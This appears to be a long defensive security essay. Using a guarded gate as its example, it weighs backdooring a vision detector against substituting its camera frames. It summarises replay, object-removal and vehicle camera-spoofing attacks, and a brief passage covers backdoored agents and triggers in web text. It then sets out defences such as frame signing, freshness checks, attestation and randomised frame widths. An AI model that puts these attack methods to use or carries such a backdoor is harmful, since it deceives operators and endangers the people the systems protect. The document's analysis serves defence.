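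In four high-risk driving scenarios, the attack succeeded every time when nothing intervened. It still succeeded 82.6% of the time against a simulated driver, collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. The same safeguards stopped every attack that used random changes or a standard method of making adversarial examples. Timing mattered here too, with attacks at well-chosen moments producing 28.6 times as many hazards as attacks at random moments.

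In most cars, emergency braking relies partly on the same estimate of the car ahead, so it is not a fully independent safeguard. If the estimate is wrong, the brakes may come on too late. The gate's rule of three detections in a row has the same weakness, because all three frames arrive by the same path.

Zhou and colleagues rejected replaying recorded video because it wouldn't match the changing road and the driver would easily notice. They also chose not to falsify the system's commands directly, since the driver or the safety features might catch that sooner. An intruder at the gate has less reason to avoid replaying video, because the road doesn't change at night and the guard may be looking at the same false picture as the detector.

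Both vehicle studies assume an attacker who can already read and change the camera's frames. Jha and colleagues state that they don't address how the attacker gained this access. The two studies therefore don't establish how likely such an attack is, and neither do Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on robot cars.

Preprocessing is the last stage before the model. Zhang (2024), in *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, a presentation for a Chinese industry alliance on digital identity, follows a face check on a web page and identifies three places where false pictures can get in: when the page requests frames from the browser, when the browser gets them from the operating system, and when the page's own code selects a frame, processes it and signs it. The third is the most deceptive because the code signs whatever it has received, so the server gets a valid signature even if the false picture came in earlier.

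An intruder at the gate who controlled the preprocessing could avoid detection by moving the crop so that the gate fell outside the picture, without having to draw or record anything. The detector would correctly report that the cropped picture contained nobody. If the computer stores frames before it crops them, the recording would show the intruder in plain view, and an investigator might well blame the model for missing a person whose picture it never received.

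## Deciding whether to protect the model or its inputs first

Suppose the owner of the gate can pay for only one improvement this year. The owner could either replace the free detector with one from a trusted supplier and test it for backdoors, or protect the cable, the guardhouse computer and the frames that pass through them. The better choice depends on how an intruder is most likely to get past the alarm. There is a strong argument that input substitution is the more effective attack, but the attacker must first compromise the host computer, which may be the hardest step.

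### The argument for protecting the inputs

A detector's test score measures how often it is right about the frames it receives, but the guard needs to know how often it will find an intruder at the gate, which also depends on whether those frames are genuine. Let a be the share of intruders the detector finds when the frames are genuine, and q the share of intrusions during which the frames are genuine. A replayed frame of the empty road shows nobody, so the detector finds the intruder in about a × q of all intrusions. If a is 0.98 and q is 0.9, that is 88.2%. A perfect detector would raise the figure to 90%, while raising q to 0.99 would bring it to about 97%.

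Perfecting the inputs helps more than perfecting the detector when q is lower than a. For most intruders a is high, so the inputs are the weaker point even if attacks on them are fairly rare. For an intruder who knows a backdoor's trigger, a might be 0.05, and then the model is the weaker point.

Whoever controls the host can choose the input. An intruder on the guardhouse computer can give the detector any picture that has the right format and arrives on time. How freely the intruder can choose depends on who else sees the picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) classify attackers by limits of this kind in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The most restricted attacker may make only unnoticeable changes to a picture that somebody else chose, and the least restricted may submit anything. A third attacker, between these two, may submit any input that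 looks real to a person. A black frame might be enough if nobody is watching the guardhouse screen. If the guard is watching, the intruder at the gate is in the middle position and can use last night's video, which looks real because it is real footage.

The intruder needs no access to training, no trigger in the scene and no knowledge of how the target detector works. Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, tested such an attack on video from a road intersection in South Carolina, where roadside computers look for pedestrians and warn approaching cars. Their attack software finds people in each frame with its own detector, which can be any detector that is fast enough. It then finds the most recent earlier frame in which the same spot was empty, copies that patch of background over the person and blends the edges.

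The attack cut detections by up to 97.59% and succeeded in 94.48% of frames. It processed each frame in 0.074 to 0.172 seconds, or roughly 6 to 13 frames a second, so the fastest version could keep up with the gate's ten. Several ready-made tamper detectors did poorly at distinguishing the altered frames from real ones. The altered frames also scored as very similar to the originals, but these scores cover the whole picture, so a clumsy patch over a small figure would hardly lower them. The method needs a fixed camera, and Hasan and colleagues assume the attacker already has access to the roadside computer or its video stream.

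Removing the intruder's software from the computer stops the attack, but retraining the detector doesn't, because its output for a replayed frame is already correct.

If all this is right, an attacker who controls the host can defeat the detector. It doesn't follow that an attacker can easily get that control, or would choose this route over others.

### What attackers choose in practice

Many papers on adversarial examples begin with an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind already knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs however well its classifier resists stickers.

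Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a checkpoint with both face recognition and human guards. An impostor would rather wear a good mask, which might fool the guards too, than patterned glasses that fool only the software.

These examples support the idea that attackers will go around a model if that takes less effort than defeating it, but they don't show that attackers will substitute its inputs. A fallen sign changes the scene, and the camera records that scene correctly, so protecting the cable and the computer would make no difference.

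The paper also contains a disagreement about how to judge a model. Its main text argues that a defence which causes more errors on ordinary inputs makes a system less secure, because an attacker can try ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors, replies that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. Backdoors support Goodfellow's view, since anyone who knows the trigger can cause an error at will.

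Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, compare how difficult different attacks are more directly. They had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and tried to break them. They consider it trivial for an attacker who can replace the image to cause serious harm. An attacker who can only change the scene needs a projector or a specially designed object, which takes more money or expertise, and in video the effect of such an object comes and goes from frame to frame. But how hard it is to get the access needed to replace the image varies widely, and in many of the systems they examined, attackers had no way to do it.

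#### Spam, phishing and a contest

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looks at how people attack working systems. The title refers to the gradient-based searches that researchers commonly use to make adversarial examples. The paper's first case is Facebook, where a spammer has to get past four layers of checks for automated posting, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and finally forbidden content. The neural networks that researchers usually attack are in the last layer, and a spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer stopped it.

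The researchers also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to confuse it. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). These tricks need no gradients, and phishers have used some of them for decades. But the sample may have missed the most skilful attacks, because it excluded pages that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence.

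The third case is a contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely.

| Place | Queries sent to the detectors | Time taken, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, 42 days |
| 2nd | 343 | not given |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, 12 days |
| 4th | 9,982 | not given |

Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, and the winners' attack needed the fewest. But it also took the longest and depended on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. A defender comparing a backdoor with a replay should likewise consider the attacker's time and skills. A replay requires little knowledge of machine learning, but the attacker must be able to break into a computer and handle its video software.

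*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. This lack of evidence is a weak reason to ignore attacks on models, since Apruzzese and colleagues concede that investigators can rarely tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could run a similar search by random trial, without computing gradients.

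The three cases are good evidence that an attacker has to defeat more than the model. They provide little evidence about host compromise, because all the attackers sent their inputs through the system's normal input channels.

#### What practitioners report

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access in their systems.

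| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the training data | 71.6% |
| Outsiders can reach both the training data and the inputs during operation | 4.7% |
| Outsiders can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot reach the model | 34.6% |
| They fine-tune models from third parties | 48.1% |

A textbook backdoor attack needs access to both the training data and the later inputs, and only about 13 respondents reported such access. Most of the published backdoor attacks that the survey used for comparison also altered 10–30% of the training data, which few outsiders could do. This seems to favour protecting the inputs first.

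The last row supports the opposite choice. A supplier can plant a backdoor without access to the customer's data, and nearly half the respondents used other people's models. Some respondents kept their training data private but had collected part of it from public sources, where an outsider could have altered it beforehand.

The answers are self-reported and cover only the kinds of access that respondents knew about. They describe which attacks are possible but not how often anyone tries them. Grosse and colleagues did not ask how often intruders take over the computers that run models, so the survey gives no estimate of that risk.

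#### Is a more robust model worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should improve the system around a model before they make the model itself more robust. Their main reason is that robust models usually make more errors on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

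z < A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and attackers supply 1% of its inputs, switching to a robust model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. This ignores the extra cost of training the robust model.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. At the gate, an ordinary error might mean a false alarm, while a successful attack means a burglary. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same model allows a loss of almost 9 points.

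Raff and colleagues also rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for the average company. This rating is their own judgement, and it seems too dismissive for models trained on web text, because some backdoors need few documents, which an outsider can publish cheaply.

### How hard is it to compromise the host?

No published figure answers this for a camera like the one at the gate, and the vehicle experiments all start after the break-in.

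Some attackers already control the device that supplies the input. In the Chinese tax-invoice fraud, the phone belonged to the people who were trying to pass the check, so they didn't need to break into it. At the gate, an intruder would need a weak password, a flaw in the software, a dishonest employee or a few minutes alone in the guardhouse. An intruder who reaches only the cable can also replace frames if the link is unprotected, and a cable on a pole may be easier to reach than a locked computer.

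An attacker can sometimes falsify the picture without any access to the electronics. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attacker who scratches a camera's lens so that a neural network misjudges the distance to another vehicle. The attacker doesn't touch the software or the data path and is gone by the time the scratch takes effect. However, designing the scratch requires approximate knowledge of the camera and the type of model, and the attacker can't adjust it later. An attacker who avoids compromising the host therefore gives up much of what makes input substitution attractive, since substitution works without knowledge of the model and lets the attacker choose when to act.

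### Why not forge the output?

An intruder who controls the guardhouse computer could tamper with the output instead of the frames. That takes less work than preparing a video, and it is the better attack if people rely only on the alarm. Raff and colleagues make a similar argument about hospitals, where someone who wants to change a diagnosis would find it easier to alter the patient's record than to design a scan that misleads a model.

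An attacker still has reason to prefer a false input when somebody checks the output against the picture. If the guard has the live video on a screen, he would see the intruder even though the alarm stayed silent, but a false video would deceive both him and the detector. In the hospital, a doctor who reopened the scan could notice that it contradicted a forged record, but the CT experiment suggests that the doctor would probably believe a forged scan.

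Protecting the inputs first is also better when the model runs somewhere the intruder can't reach. If the guardhouse computer only forwards frames to a security company, which runs the detector on its own server, the intruder has no detector output to forge on that computer. Identity checks on phones often work this way.

Several programs may also use the same frames. One might look for people, another might read number plates and a third might store the recording. Forging all their outputs consistently would take a lot of work, but a single false video of an empty road would make them all match, including the recording an investigator would later watch.

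The owner therefore has to check where the system makes its decision before buying cameras that sign their frames. If the detector and the alarm software both run on the guardhouse computer, signed frames alone would push the intruder towards forging the output instead, so the computer and the alarm signal need protection too.

### What a backdoor can do that substitution can't

A backdoor in the free detector reaches every site that downloads the file, including sites the attacker has never heard of. An attacker who substitutes inputs has to get access to each site's computer or camera link.

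A backdoor also survives an ordinary clean-up. An owner who finds malicious software on the guardhouse computer will usually wipe it and reinstall everything. This stops the input substitution, but the backdoor returns if the owner copies back the same weights file.

Disconnecting the computer from the internet stops a remote intruder from reaching the camera frames, but it gives little protection against a backdoor. The backdoor arrives in the weights file that the installer copies onto the computer, and anyone can activate it by wearing a T-shirt that carries the trigger. At a site with no outside connection and a locked guardhouse, the model may well be the easier target.

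These advantages require planning. The attacker has to plant the backdoor before the site installs the model, guess what the model will do there and hope that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. A burglar who first notices the gate after the model is installed is too late to poison its training data but could still try to tamper with the cable.

An attacker can also combine the two. An intruder with one night's access to the guardhouse could swap the weights file for a backdoored copy, remove all other traces and come back months later wearing the trigger. Checking the file against a trusted hash would reveal the swap, but scanning for malicious programs might not. An attacker could also use a backdoor to replace inputs. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues built download and run the attacker's program, which could then take over the computer and replace the inputs of any other model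 on it.

### A break-even calculation

This example uses invented probabilities to illustrate what the decision depends on. Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 chance of planting a backdoor in the gate's detector. A planted backdoor has a 0.6 chance of surviving fine-tuning and testing, and the attacker has a 0.7 chance of successfully triggering one that survives at the gate.

chance of success with a backdoor = 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126

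For input substitution, let h be the chance that the attacker compromises the host. If that happens, suppose there is a 0.7 chance that nobody notices in time and a 0.95 chance that the false frames keep the alarm silent.

chance of success with substitution = h × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665h

The two dangers are equal when h, the attacker's chance of compromising the host, is 0.126 / 0.665, or about 0.19. Above that, substitution is the greater danger. The 0.95 is close to the success rate that Hasan and colleagues measured, but theirs is a share of frames, and an intrusion lasts many frames.

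The break-even point moves a great deal when the other numbers change.

| Change | Backdoor succeeds | Substitution succeeds | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.665h | 0.19 |
| Chance of planting a backdoor falls from 0.3 to 0.03 | 0.0126 | 0.665h | 0.02 |
| Chance that substitution goes unnoticed falls from 0.7 to 0.2 | 0.126 | 0.19h | 0.66 |

The second row may better describe the threat from a local burglar, who is unlikely to have any influence over the detector's training. The third might describe a site where a second camera, connected to a separate computer, covers the same road.

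Now suppose h is 0.3, so that substitution has about a 0.20 chance of success, and the attacker knows the odds and picks the better attack. Halving the chance of a planted backdoor would gain the owner nothing, because this attacker would use substitution anyway. Halving h would cut the chance of successful substitution to about 0.10, and the attacker would switch to the backdoor, which has a 0.126 chance. The owner's risk would fall from 0.20 to 0.126, and any further money should then go to protecting the model. Raff and colleagues expect the same shift over time as a company improves its ordinary security, until attacking the model becomes the easiest way in.

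Real attackers don't all have the same choices. A dishonest worker at the labelling firm may be able to poison data but not know how to break into computers, so reducing h would not stop that person. The owner should do the calculation separately for each kind of attacker in the threat model.

### One model at 1,000 sites

Suppose 1,000 sites use the same detector, the attacker tries to breach all of them, and the probabilities stay the same. The attacker now has to plant the backdoor and get it past testing only once for all the sites, and the chance of doing both is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If both succeed, the trigger works at about 700 sites. For substitution, assume the attacker has to compromise each site's computer separately and that success at one site doesn't affect the others.

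| | Backdoor in the shared model | Substitution, h = 0.19 | Substitution, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites breached | 126 | 126 | about 7 |
| Chance that no site is breached | 82% | almost 0 | 0.1% |
| Chance that more than 500 are breached | 18% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The two attacks still cause the same average loss at h = 0.19, but the backdoor usually does nothing and occasionally causes losses at hundreds of sites at once. Substitution causes a steady number of separate losses, and even at h = 0.01 at least one site is almost certain to suffer one. A company that insures all 1,000 sites might fear the backdoor more, while the owner of a single site has the same 0.126 risk as before.

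The comparison also depends on effort. The attacker plants the backdoor once but would have to compromise about 190 computers to breach 126 sites by input substitution. This difference matters most when the attacker can deliver the trigger remotely, for example in text that an agent reads. If someone has to walk up to each gate wearing the trigger T-shirt, using the backdoor at 1,000 sites is also a lot of work.

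Defence has the same economies of scale. If 1,000 sites share the cost of a thorough $20,000 test of the detector, each pays $20, but a single owner might sensibly spend the $20,000 on the guardhouse instead. The supplier should therefore start by protecting the model, and each site by protecting its own input path. Raff and colleagues likewise say that suppliers whose models other companies build on have a special reason to worry about attacks on the model, as do governments and banks.

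This division does not hold if the sites also share computer management. If all 1,000 guardhouse computers install updates from one server, an intruder on that server could replace the inputs at every site at once. Substitution would then carry the same risk of mass failure as the backdoor, and the update server would need protection before the model or any single camera.

### What to protect first

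Whether to protect the model or its inputs first depends mainly on who controls the device and how many users share the model. On a phone, the applicant controls the device, so h is close to 1. With the other invented numbers unchanged, substitution would succeed about 66% of the time and the backdoor 13%.

The choice is harder for a vehicle because the manufacturer has to deal with two kinds of attack. Someone who wants to harm one driver would attack that car's camera, link or computer, while someone who wants to harm thousands would attack the model or the update system. Because a passenger's life can depend on any frame, the manufacturer should secure an unprotected camera link without waiting for a better model. Images from a scratched lens would still be flawed even if the link were protected, which is a reason to compare the camera with another kind of sensor.

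The usual order is reversed for an assistant trained on web data, and its owner should protect the model first. Anyone can send the assistant text or publish a page for it to read, so an attacker seldom needs to break into the input path. Its training data also come partly from strangers, and one backdoor would reach every user. Since no test can rule out a backdoor, the owner should also limit what the assistant can do without a person's approval.

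| Deployment | Protect first | Main reason | Protect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone identity check | Evidence that the frames came from the phone's camera just now | The person taking the check controls the phone | The model's ability to recognise masks and face swaps |
| Vehicle | The camera link, the driving computer and the update system | One false frame can cause a crash, and one false update can reach the whole fleet | The shared model, and agreement between different sensors |
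| Site camera | The cable, the guardhouse computer and the alarm signal | A replay needs no knowledge of the detector and can deceive the guard too | The detector, or the detector first if the site is isolated and well locked |
| Web-trained assistant | The training sources, the choice of supplier and the actions that need approval | Outsiders can supply both the poison and the trigger | The computer it runs on and its connections to other tools |

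## Securing the path from sensor to model

Suppose the gate's owner decides to protect the cable, the guardhouse computer and the alarm signal before paying for a better detector. The work has five steps, and their order matters because each leaves a gap that the next one closes.

| Step | What it stops at the gate | What an intruder could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign frames inside the camera | Sending an invented or edited video down the cable | Replay last night's signed frames |
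| Add freshness | Replaying last night's frames | Steal the signing key and sign a false video |
| Protect the key | Copying the key out of the camera | Make the guardhouse computer accept frames with no valid signature |
| Check signatures where the intruder has no control | Faking the result of the check | Change frames after the check |
| Attest the software that handles frames afterwards | Running altered software unnoticed | Hold a photograph in front of the lens |

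### Signing inside the camera

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called keys. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a hash of the video. Anyone with the matching public key can check that signature but can't make a new one. The camera's manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to that camera.

Nuclear inspectors have relied on cameras of this kind for years. In 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had more than 1,400 cameras worldwide to watch for diversion of nuclear material. The operators of the plants may have something to hide, so the agency can't trust anything around the cameras. Its current camera has a tamper-indicating case and, according to the IAEA, three layers of cryptographic protection. An inner unit holds the image sensor, the critical electronics and the keys, and actively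 detects tampering. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi dated the design to about 2007 and expected the agency to need new cameras from 2025 (*Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, 2016).

ONVIF, an industry body whose standards let security equipment from different makers work together, has drafted a standard for signing ordinary surveillance video. ONVIF (2026) announced a release candidate in August and expects to publish the final version at the end of the year.

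ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) relies on how cameras compress video. A camera sends one complete picture, then a series of frames that record mostly what has changed, then another complete picture. Each complete picture and the frames that depend on it make up a group. Suppose the gate camera puts ten frames, or one second of video, in each group.

1. The camera hashes the complete picture. Call the result h₀.
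2. It hashes each later frame F in the group, then hashes the result together with h₀, so that the frame's final hash is H(h₀, H(F)). Changing the complete picture therefore changes every hash in the group.
3. It hashes the whole list of hashes into a single value.
4. It adds a counter, the start and end times, and the hash of the first picture in the previous group, which fixes the order of the groups.
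5. Secure hardware in the camera signs all this, and the camera inserts the signature into the video stream, where ordinary players ignore it.

The receiver repeats the hashing and checks the signature with the camera's public key, which is sent in the stream with its certificates. The receiver needs the root certificate to trust the others, and must get it from outside the stream. Otherwise, an intruder could send a false video with a complete set of false certificates.

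The check has four possible results: authentic, authentic with missing parts, not signed, and not authentic. At the gate, only the first should count as a pass. Anyone with access to the cable can strip out the signatures, which changes the result to "not signed". An intruder could also drop the frames that show them on camera, which would give "authentic with missing parts".

The camera can't sign a group of frames until the group ends, so the signature always arrives late. If signing takes half a second, the receiver can't confirm the first frame of a one-second group until about 1.5 seconds after the camera captured it. The detector shouldn't wait for the signature. It can report a person at once, and the receiver can raise a separate alarm if the signature then fails. The last frames before a stream stops may have no signature, so a stopped stream should raise an alarm too.

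A delay of 1.5 seconds is too long for a car, which covers 45 metres in that time at 30 metres a second. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) describes the Camera Security Framework of the MIPI Alliance, an industry group. The framework protects data between a car's cameras and its computer, and attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each packet or frame. A MAC does a similar job to a signature but uses one secret key that both ends share. It is quick to compute, but anyone who steals the key from either end can forge frames, and an outside investigator can't tell which end produced a given frame.

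### How close to the sensor the signing starts

A signature protects frames only after the device signs them. Jang points out that in nearly all phones and cameras, the link between the image sensor and the processor is neither encrypted nor authenticated. Jang also notes that commercially available adapters can feed other video into this link, and the phone's software might then sign that video.

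A camera that signs its output still sends the pixel values across its circuit board before signing them. *Lightweight True In-Pixel Encryption with FeFET Enabled Pixel Design for Secure Imaging* (2026) proposes sensors in which each pixel encrypts its own output, so readable values never leave the pixel array. For the gate, a sealed case that shows if someone has opened it is more practical, because an intruder would have to climb the pole and take the camera apart to reach that wiring.

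ONVIF's documents differ on where the protection begins. ONVIF tells courts in its question-and-answer page, *Media Signing Add-on*, that signing proves the video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor. In the specification, it promises only that nobody has manipulated the video since it left the device. The difference matters because the signing device can be a video encoder, which compresses the signal from a separate camera. Someone could unplug that camera, connect a video player to the encoder, and get a valid signature. The installer should therefore check that the camera itself does the signing.

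### Freshness

Frames signed last night still have valid signatures tonight. The checks that ONVIF lists for a receiver cover the certificates, the signature, the hashes and the order of the frames, but don't compare the signed time with the present time. That makes sense for a court examining an old recording, but a receiver at the gate has to make the comparison, or it could accept a replay as authentic.

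A receiver can detect replayed video by checking a counter or a timestamp attached to each group of frames. If it remembers the last counter value, it can reject any group with a lower one, but it loses this protection if it restarts and forgets the value. Checking timestamps relies on the camera's clock. An intruder who can set that clock forward could record an empty road tonight with tomorrow's date and replay the video tomorrow, so the camera needs a time source that the intruder can't change.

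A random challenge doesn't depend on clocks. The receiver sends the camera a new random number every second, and the camera includes it in its next signature. A recording from last night can't contain the current number because it hadn't been chosen yet. An intruder could still delay live frames by up to the receiver's response time limit, so that limit should be short.

### Protecting the keys

An intruder who copies the private key can sign any video. Jang cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras and so broke both makers' systems for authenticating images.

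*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) recommends a different key for each device, so that a thief who extracts one key can imitate only one camera. Each key should also stay inside a chip that can use it but never releases it. The camera maker Axis says each of its cameras has a unique video signing key in tamper-protected hardware. Camera owners also need a list of the keys in use and a way to cancel a key when a camera goes missing.

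An intruder who takes over the camera's software could have the chip sign a false frame without seeing the key, because that software controls what the chip signs. The camera should therefore run only software that its maker has signed, and the installer should replace the default password.

### Where to check the signature

Suppose the installer puts a small device between the cable and the guardhouse computer to check every signature. A replay on the cable fails the check. But an intruder who controls the computer can wait until a genuine frame passes the check, then replace it in memory. The log will show valid signatures all night, even though the detector received none of the signed frames.

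| Where the check takes place | Intruder replaces frames on the cable | Intruder controls the guardhouse computer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate device in front of the computer | Detected | Missed, because the frames change after the check |
| Ordinary program on the computer | Detected | Missed, because the intruder can make the program report success |
| Isolated part of the computer's processor, which also runs the detector | Detected | Detected, if the isolation holds |
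| Security company's server, which also runs the detector | Detected | Detected, because the altered frames reach the server without valid signatures |

The last two arrangements work because the intruder controls nothing between the check and the detector. The IAEA can do something similar by having inspectors review signed images themselves, away from the plant operator's computers.

The isolated part of a processor is called a trusted execution environment. Its hardware keeps its memory separate from the main operating system, so malicious software in the main system can't read or change it. Jang proposes checking the sensor's frames there, converting them to ordinary image files and signing those files before any normal program receives them. The environment may lack the memory or speed to run a detector as well. The remote server is probably easier for the gate, provided it raises an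 alarm whenever the frames stop arriving.

### Attesting the software that handles the frames

A signature can't authenticate a frame all the way to the model, because the pixels no longer match the signed hash once software decodes, crops and resizes the picture. The defender then has to rely on the software that made those changes, and attestation provides evidence of what that software is.

When the guardhouse computer starts, a security chip records a hash of each program before it runs. The security company's server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the recorded hashes. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an answer the computer gave before the break-in. The server then compares the hashes with those of the approved software. This comparison must run on another machine because a compromised computer could report a match even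 if the hashes differed.

The list of hashes should include the detector's weights and settings as well as its program. Otherwise an intruder could change the crop setting so that the gate falls outside the picture, and every hash would still match.

This kind of attestation shows what the computer loaded, but not everything that has happened since. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved program can change its memory without changing the recorded hash, and a Rowhammer attack can do the same by flipping bits in memory. The computer therefore needs security updates, and regular restarts so that the chip measures the software again.

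The alarm signal needs the same protection as the frames. If the detector sends the guard's desk a signed, numbered message every second, an intruder can't silence the alarm by cutting the wire or replaying an old "all clear".

### A genuine picture of a false scene

All five steps can work perfectly even when the camera is pointed at a photograph of an empty road. A signature can confirm which device captured an image and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real.

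The same limit applies to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to photographs and videos. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that the C2PA specifications make only two security claims: that a checker can detect tampering with the record, and that it can detect changes to the parts of the file that the signature covers. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds that a valid signature identifies the key that signed the record but doesn't make the record's statements true.

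Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, studied this problem for nuclear inspections in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a paper for a 2014 IAEA symposium. They considered places too radioactive for a camera, where mirrors would send the image through a pipe several metres long to a camera behind a shield wall. Someone could open the pipe and insert a different image. The camera would sign that image, and no check on the digital data would detect the switch.

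One defence against input substitution is to change the scene in a way an attacker can't predict, then check for the change in the picture. A lamp near the camera projects a spot onto something in the scene, along nearly the same path that light takes from the scene to the camera. The system randomly varies the spot's colour, brightness or timing. Software subtracts a frame without the spot from a frame with it, and the difference should match what the lamp did. A substituted photograph or recording would not contain the right pattern.

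Baldwin and colleagues built a model of the system with the camera about 2 metres from the mirrors and lamps in four colours from blue to infrared. A blue spot on a toolbox was visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room. They had yet to automate the comparison or synchronise the lamp with the camera. They also didn't report any attempt to fool the system, so their claim that it would "easily" expose a false image source is reasonable but untested.

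An infrared lamp that flashes at random would suit the gate, where the road is dark and the camera doesn't move. It would reveal a replayed video, because the flashes would come at the wrong times, and a printed photograph of the road, if the paper reflected the light differently from the road. It could also make it harder to hide a person by patching in background from an earlier frame, because the patch would have that frame's lighting. But an attacker who can measure the flashes in the live frames could imitate them, given enough time and skill.

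Baldwin and colleagues also suggest placing cameras so that each one appears in another's view. Anyone who hung a picture in front of one camera would then be visible to another.

### Changing the frame width at random

The same idea can protect a link that has no cryptography. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, consider a thief who wants to stop a vehicle and steal it or its cargo. Modern cars guard the network that carries commands to the brakes, so the thief instead breaks into a less protected computer on the car's Ethernet network, which also carries the camera's video, and inserts a stop sign or a red light into the pictures. The driver-assistance system then brings the car safely to a halt.

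Peri and Wool built a tool that could replace a whole camera frame, a horizontal stripe of it, or a small patch containing only a road sign. They tested it on the camera network of a Kia Niro fitted with experimental driving software. A standard object detector recognised the false signs. The detector stood in for the car's own response, so the experiment doesn't show a car stopping.

#### Passive detectors

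They first tried detectors that only observe the video. Some check the data sent with each frame, such as its dimensions, frame number and timestamp, but an attacker who watches the traffic can copy those values. Others check the images for nearly identical consecutive frames, a sudden change in the mix of colours, or visible features that don't match from one frame to the next.

The tests used 10,000 pairs of consecutive frames from the researchers' own car and 100,000 pairs from BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos. Both the colour detector and the feature detector worked well against whole false frames. On the researchers' own data, the colour detector caught every frame with a false stop sign and raised no false alarms. To miss less than 1% of the whole-frame images of a red light, it needed a false-alarm rate above 5%, which averages more than one false alarm a second at 20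 frames a second.

The feature detector failed when a stripe covered about a tenth of the frame, but the colour detector still gave usable results. Both did no better than guessing on small patches in the public videos. The colour detector had some ability to spot stop-sign patches in the researchers' own recordings, which came from one area in spring daylight. The public videos are much more varied, so the result from them better indicates what a driver would experience.

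#### How the width defence works

Peri and Wool instead use a separate unit that commands the camera to change the width of every frame by a few pixels, at random, and then checks that the frames arrive with the widths it requested. One random bit per frame selects a width of either 1,936 or 1,934 pixels, and three bits allow eight widths. People watching the video hardly notice the changes.

A whole false frame with the wrong width raises an alarm, but a patch does not, because it leaves the stated width unchanged. However, the camera sends pixels row by row, so if the attacker prepared the patch for a different width, each row starts slightly out of place. The stop sign then appears slanted and in the wrong colours, and the object detector usually fails to recognise it.

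The car has to see the sign for about 2.58 seconds before it stops. At 20 frames a second, that means 52 successes in a row. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of frames the attacker must send is

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ + … + 1/p⁵²

For two heads in a row with a fair coin, the same formula gives 2 + 4 = 6 tosses.

With one random bit, a patch has the right width half the time, so p is 1/2. The sum is then about 9 × 10¹⁵ frames, which would take roughly 14 million years. Peri and Wool give about 15 million years.

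Whole frames do better because the checker accepts either of the last two widths it requested. It does this to avoid false alarms, since the camera sometimes changes its width one frame late. An attacker who always sends the same width fails only when both requests were for the other width, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So p is 3/4, the sum is about 12.6 million frames, and the average wait is about a week.

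The estimate of a week is too long because the formula treats frames as independent. Neighbouring frames share one of the two requests, so failures tend to cluster and leave longer runs of successes between them. Allowing for this overlap reduces the average to about five hours. The car is protected because the failures are visible. A quarter of the false frames raise an alarm, or five a second, so the attacker would have to keep going for hours without anyone reacting.

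#### What happened on the road

Peri and Wool recorded 26,232 frames during city and motorway driving, by day and by night. Pooling their counts across those conditions gives these results for whole false frames.

| Random bits per frame | Possible widths | Flagged in theory | Flagged in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 56% | 43% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 73% |

They describe the match with theory as close, which is fair for three bits but not for one. If 17% is the true rate, the same formula gives an average wait of about an hour. With three bits, the wait is in theory more than a trillion years, even allowing for the overlap, so there is little reason to use fewer.

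With three bits, the longest run of whole frames that escaped detection would last 0.2 seconds at 20 frames a second, and the longest run of recognised patches would last 0.15 seconds. Both durations are converted from tests in which the camera ran at 5 frames a second.

#### The assumption about the attacker

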